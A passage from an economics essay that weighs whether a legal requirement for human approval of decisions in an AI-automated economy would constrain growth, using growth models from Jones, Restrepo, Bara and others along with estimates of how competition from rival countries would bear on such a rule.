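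The simulations assume either that machines improve as they have in private business as a whole, or that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The last row of the table is an original estimate, which assumes that the number of decisions grows with output and the number of approvers grows with population.

| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy like computers |
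|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of income per person | 2% now, 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Time until twenty-fold slack runs out | More than a century | About 25 years |

"Infinite" income means only that the equations have no finite answer after that date. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers are still changing. Jones's slides from May 2026 show almost the same results for the slower case, but the highest growth rate labelled in the faster case has risen from 9.6 to 13 percent.

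Growth accelerates slowly mainly because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that earn a share $c$ of all income, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy. With an elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive raises output by less than a fifth. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that other models of AI-driven growth use elasticities between 0.5 and 0.67. In the same formula, output rises by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 125 percent with 0.67.

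If machines took over 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity, the paper's formula would give only a 3.6-fold rise at an elasticity of 0.3, far less than Binder's twenty-fold rise. The formula seems to leave the remaining workers where they are, whereas Binder moves everyone replaced by machines into the tasks that still need people.

A defender of approval can't use this model to show that other limits would still constrain growth under full automation, because its weak links are tasks that people do, and no such tasks would remain. As with regulatory clearance, the defender would be relying on one kind of human work to show that another kind adds little delay. The model's slow growth paths are more relevant to a world in which automation arrives gradually. An approval rule adopted in 2030 might be in force for decades in such a world.

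An approval rule might eventually slow growth, because it would create by law a task that people must always do. In one version of the model, people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. In the slower case, growth is almost the same as in the other versions for the first 75 years, but it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

### Critics who expect faster growth

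Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests five ways in which the model may underestimate growth:

- New ideas improve every task in the model, whereas firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks.
- The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself.
- Its parameters come from past decades, and AI may make new ideas easier to find.
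- It has no digital workers, whom firms could add much faster than human ones.
- A person and a machine never do a task together, so better tools can't make workers faster at bottleneck tasks.

Coey suggests extensions rather than building an alternative model, and admits that this is much easier. Most of these changes would make the number of decisions grow faster without directly helping the people who approve them, since a digital worker can't give a person's permission. But better tools for bottleneck tasks could help people examine more proposals in a day and so raise $g_H$.

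Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones mainly about timing. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He expects the remaining weak links to be mostly things like energy, not human labour, and thinks the elasticity of substitution would then stop mattering.

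This partly supports the argument for approval, because McCluskey also expects physical limits to remain. But at 30 percent growth a year, twenty-fold slack would last only about a decade. The elasticity would still matter under an approval rule, which leaves one essential task to humans.

The physical limits could loosen if people invented new kinds of capital. An engineer argues in a forum post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, that capital has grown slowly because it is expensive to make with today's technology, and that economics sets no limit on how productive the next generation of machines can be. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest. A solar panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, so an economy that ran entirely on solar power could double in a year without becoming more energy-efficient.

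The engineer's main example is a hospital MRI scanner, which often costs over a million dollars. Much of the price pays for specialised equipment that manufacturers make in small numbers, and for the skilled labour behind it. If AI supplied the labour almost free, the scanner could become much cheaper without any increase in the supply of metal. (The cost breakdown came from an AI model, and the engineer doesn't trust its exact figures.)

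If this is right, research, design and coordination could be the main obstacles to producing more capital. Approval would then lose its slack sooner, because output would grow faster and each dollar of it would probably involve more new decisions. A reply to the post argues that people will want to keep judging which outputs are useful and what to do next, and that this may take more work than many expect.

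With the fastest energy system in Binder's estimates, which could double in 16 days, twenty-fold slack would last about ten weeks.

### Slack now and a bottleneck later

In *We Won't be Missed*, economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) makes a distinction that helps to answer whether an input with slack today can still limit growth in the long run. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. Other work is supplementary, so output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and the value of an extra unit stays within bounds.

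Work can be a bottleneck under this definition even if it isn't scarce now. In the earlier example, the economy could build 400 factories a year and had approvers for 600, so approval had slack. But approval was also a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, because the economy could never build more than 600 factories a year without more approval capacity.

Restrepo lists "decision making" among the possible bottlenecks but counts judicial work as probably supplementary, although judges also make decisions. Which category an approval rule falls into depends on whether a fixed number of decisions can cover any amount of output. If people approve general rules or standard designs, and AI systems can then build any number of copies, approval may be supplementary. If every new factory needs its own decision, approval is a bottleneck.

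Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, after which the economy grows as fast as its computing power. This depends on the assumption that enough computing power can replace any human work. A rule requiring human approval makes that assumption false for one task, because no amount of computing power counts as a person's permission.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what happens if computing can never take over some essential work. Bara was thinking of physical tasks, but the mathematics also applies to approval. With an elasticity of substitution of one, growth is

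$$g_Y = (1-\beta)\,g_Q + \beta\,(g_L + g_A),$$

where $g_Q$ is the growth of computing, $g_L$ the growth in the number of workers, $g_A$ the growth of their productivity and $\beta$ the weight of the human work. If approval had a weight of 5 percent and the approvers neither increased in number nor improved, an economy whose computing grew by 59 percent a year would still grow by 56 percent. Approval would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, but a mild one.

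If the elasticity is below one, growth would eventually fall to the growth rate of approval capacity, no matter how small approval's share of tasks is. Where the law requires a decision for each project, the elasticity is probably close to zero, so this outcome is more likely than the mild one.

Bara also gives an example in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. If computing grows by 20 percent a year, machines can't take over the physical work until about 80 years after the cognitive work. Even such a large difference in computing needs delays automation for a limited time, whereas a legal requirement lasts until somebody changes the law.

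### Competition with a rival that doesn't require approval

A country might accept slower growth if it had no rivals. But if a rival grows faster by $\Delta g$ a year, the ratio of the rival's output to the country's grows as $e^{\Delta g\, t}$. The table uses the one-industry growth equation to show how long a rival that starts with the same output would take to reach twice the country's output. It assumes that the approvers always have time to spare, so approval slows growth only by adding delay.

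| Extra wait for all new capital | Time until the rival is twice as large |
|---|---|
| One week | 135 years |
| One month | 33 years |
| Three months | 12 years |
| One year | 4 years |

A country with quick approval would barely fall behind until its approvers ran out of time. Suppose two countries both grow at 59 percent, but one requires approval and has a fixed capacity for it, twenty times what it needs at first. They grow almost equally for about five years. The country that requires approval then stops growing, and its rival is three times as large after seven years and about 18 times as large after ten.

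Binder thinks competition would make it very hard to hold back an automated economy. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to a neighboring one. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if the two agreed to give it up, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the robots and AI systems. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and Binder points out that military power still depends on industrial capacity.

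His argument is about banning or giving up the technology, and an approval rule should be easier to sustain at first. While approvers have time to spare and decide quickly, a country gains little by dropping the rule, and keeping it may avoid some expensive mistakes that its rival makes. Several countries would also give up much less by agreeing to require approval than by agreeing not to automate. But a country would quickly become more tempted to drop the rule after the crossing time, when each further year under it would leave the country with little more than half the output it could have had without it.

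A government could respond by requiring approval only for larger decisions. In the factory example, requiring approval for project steps instead of design changes would raise $s$ from 2 to 20. At 59 percent growth, this would restore slack for about four more years. AI systems would then settle the 20,000 design questions in each factory by themselves.
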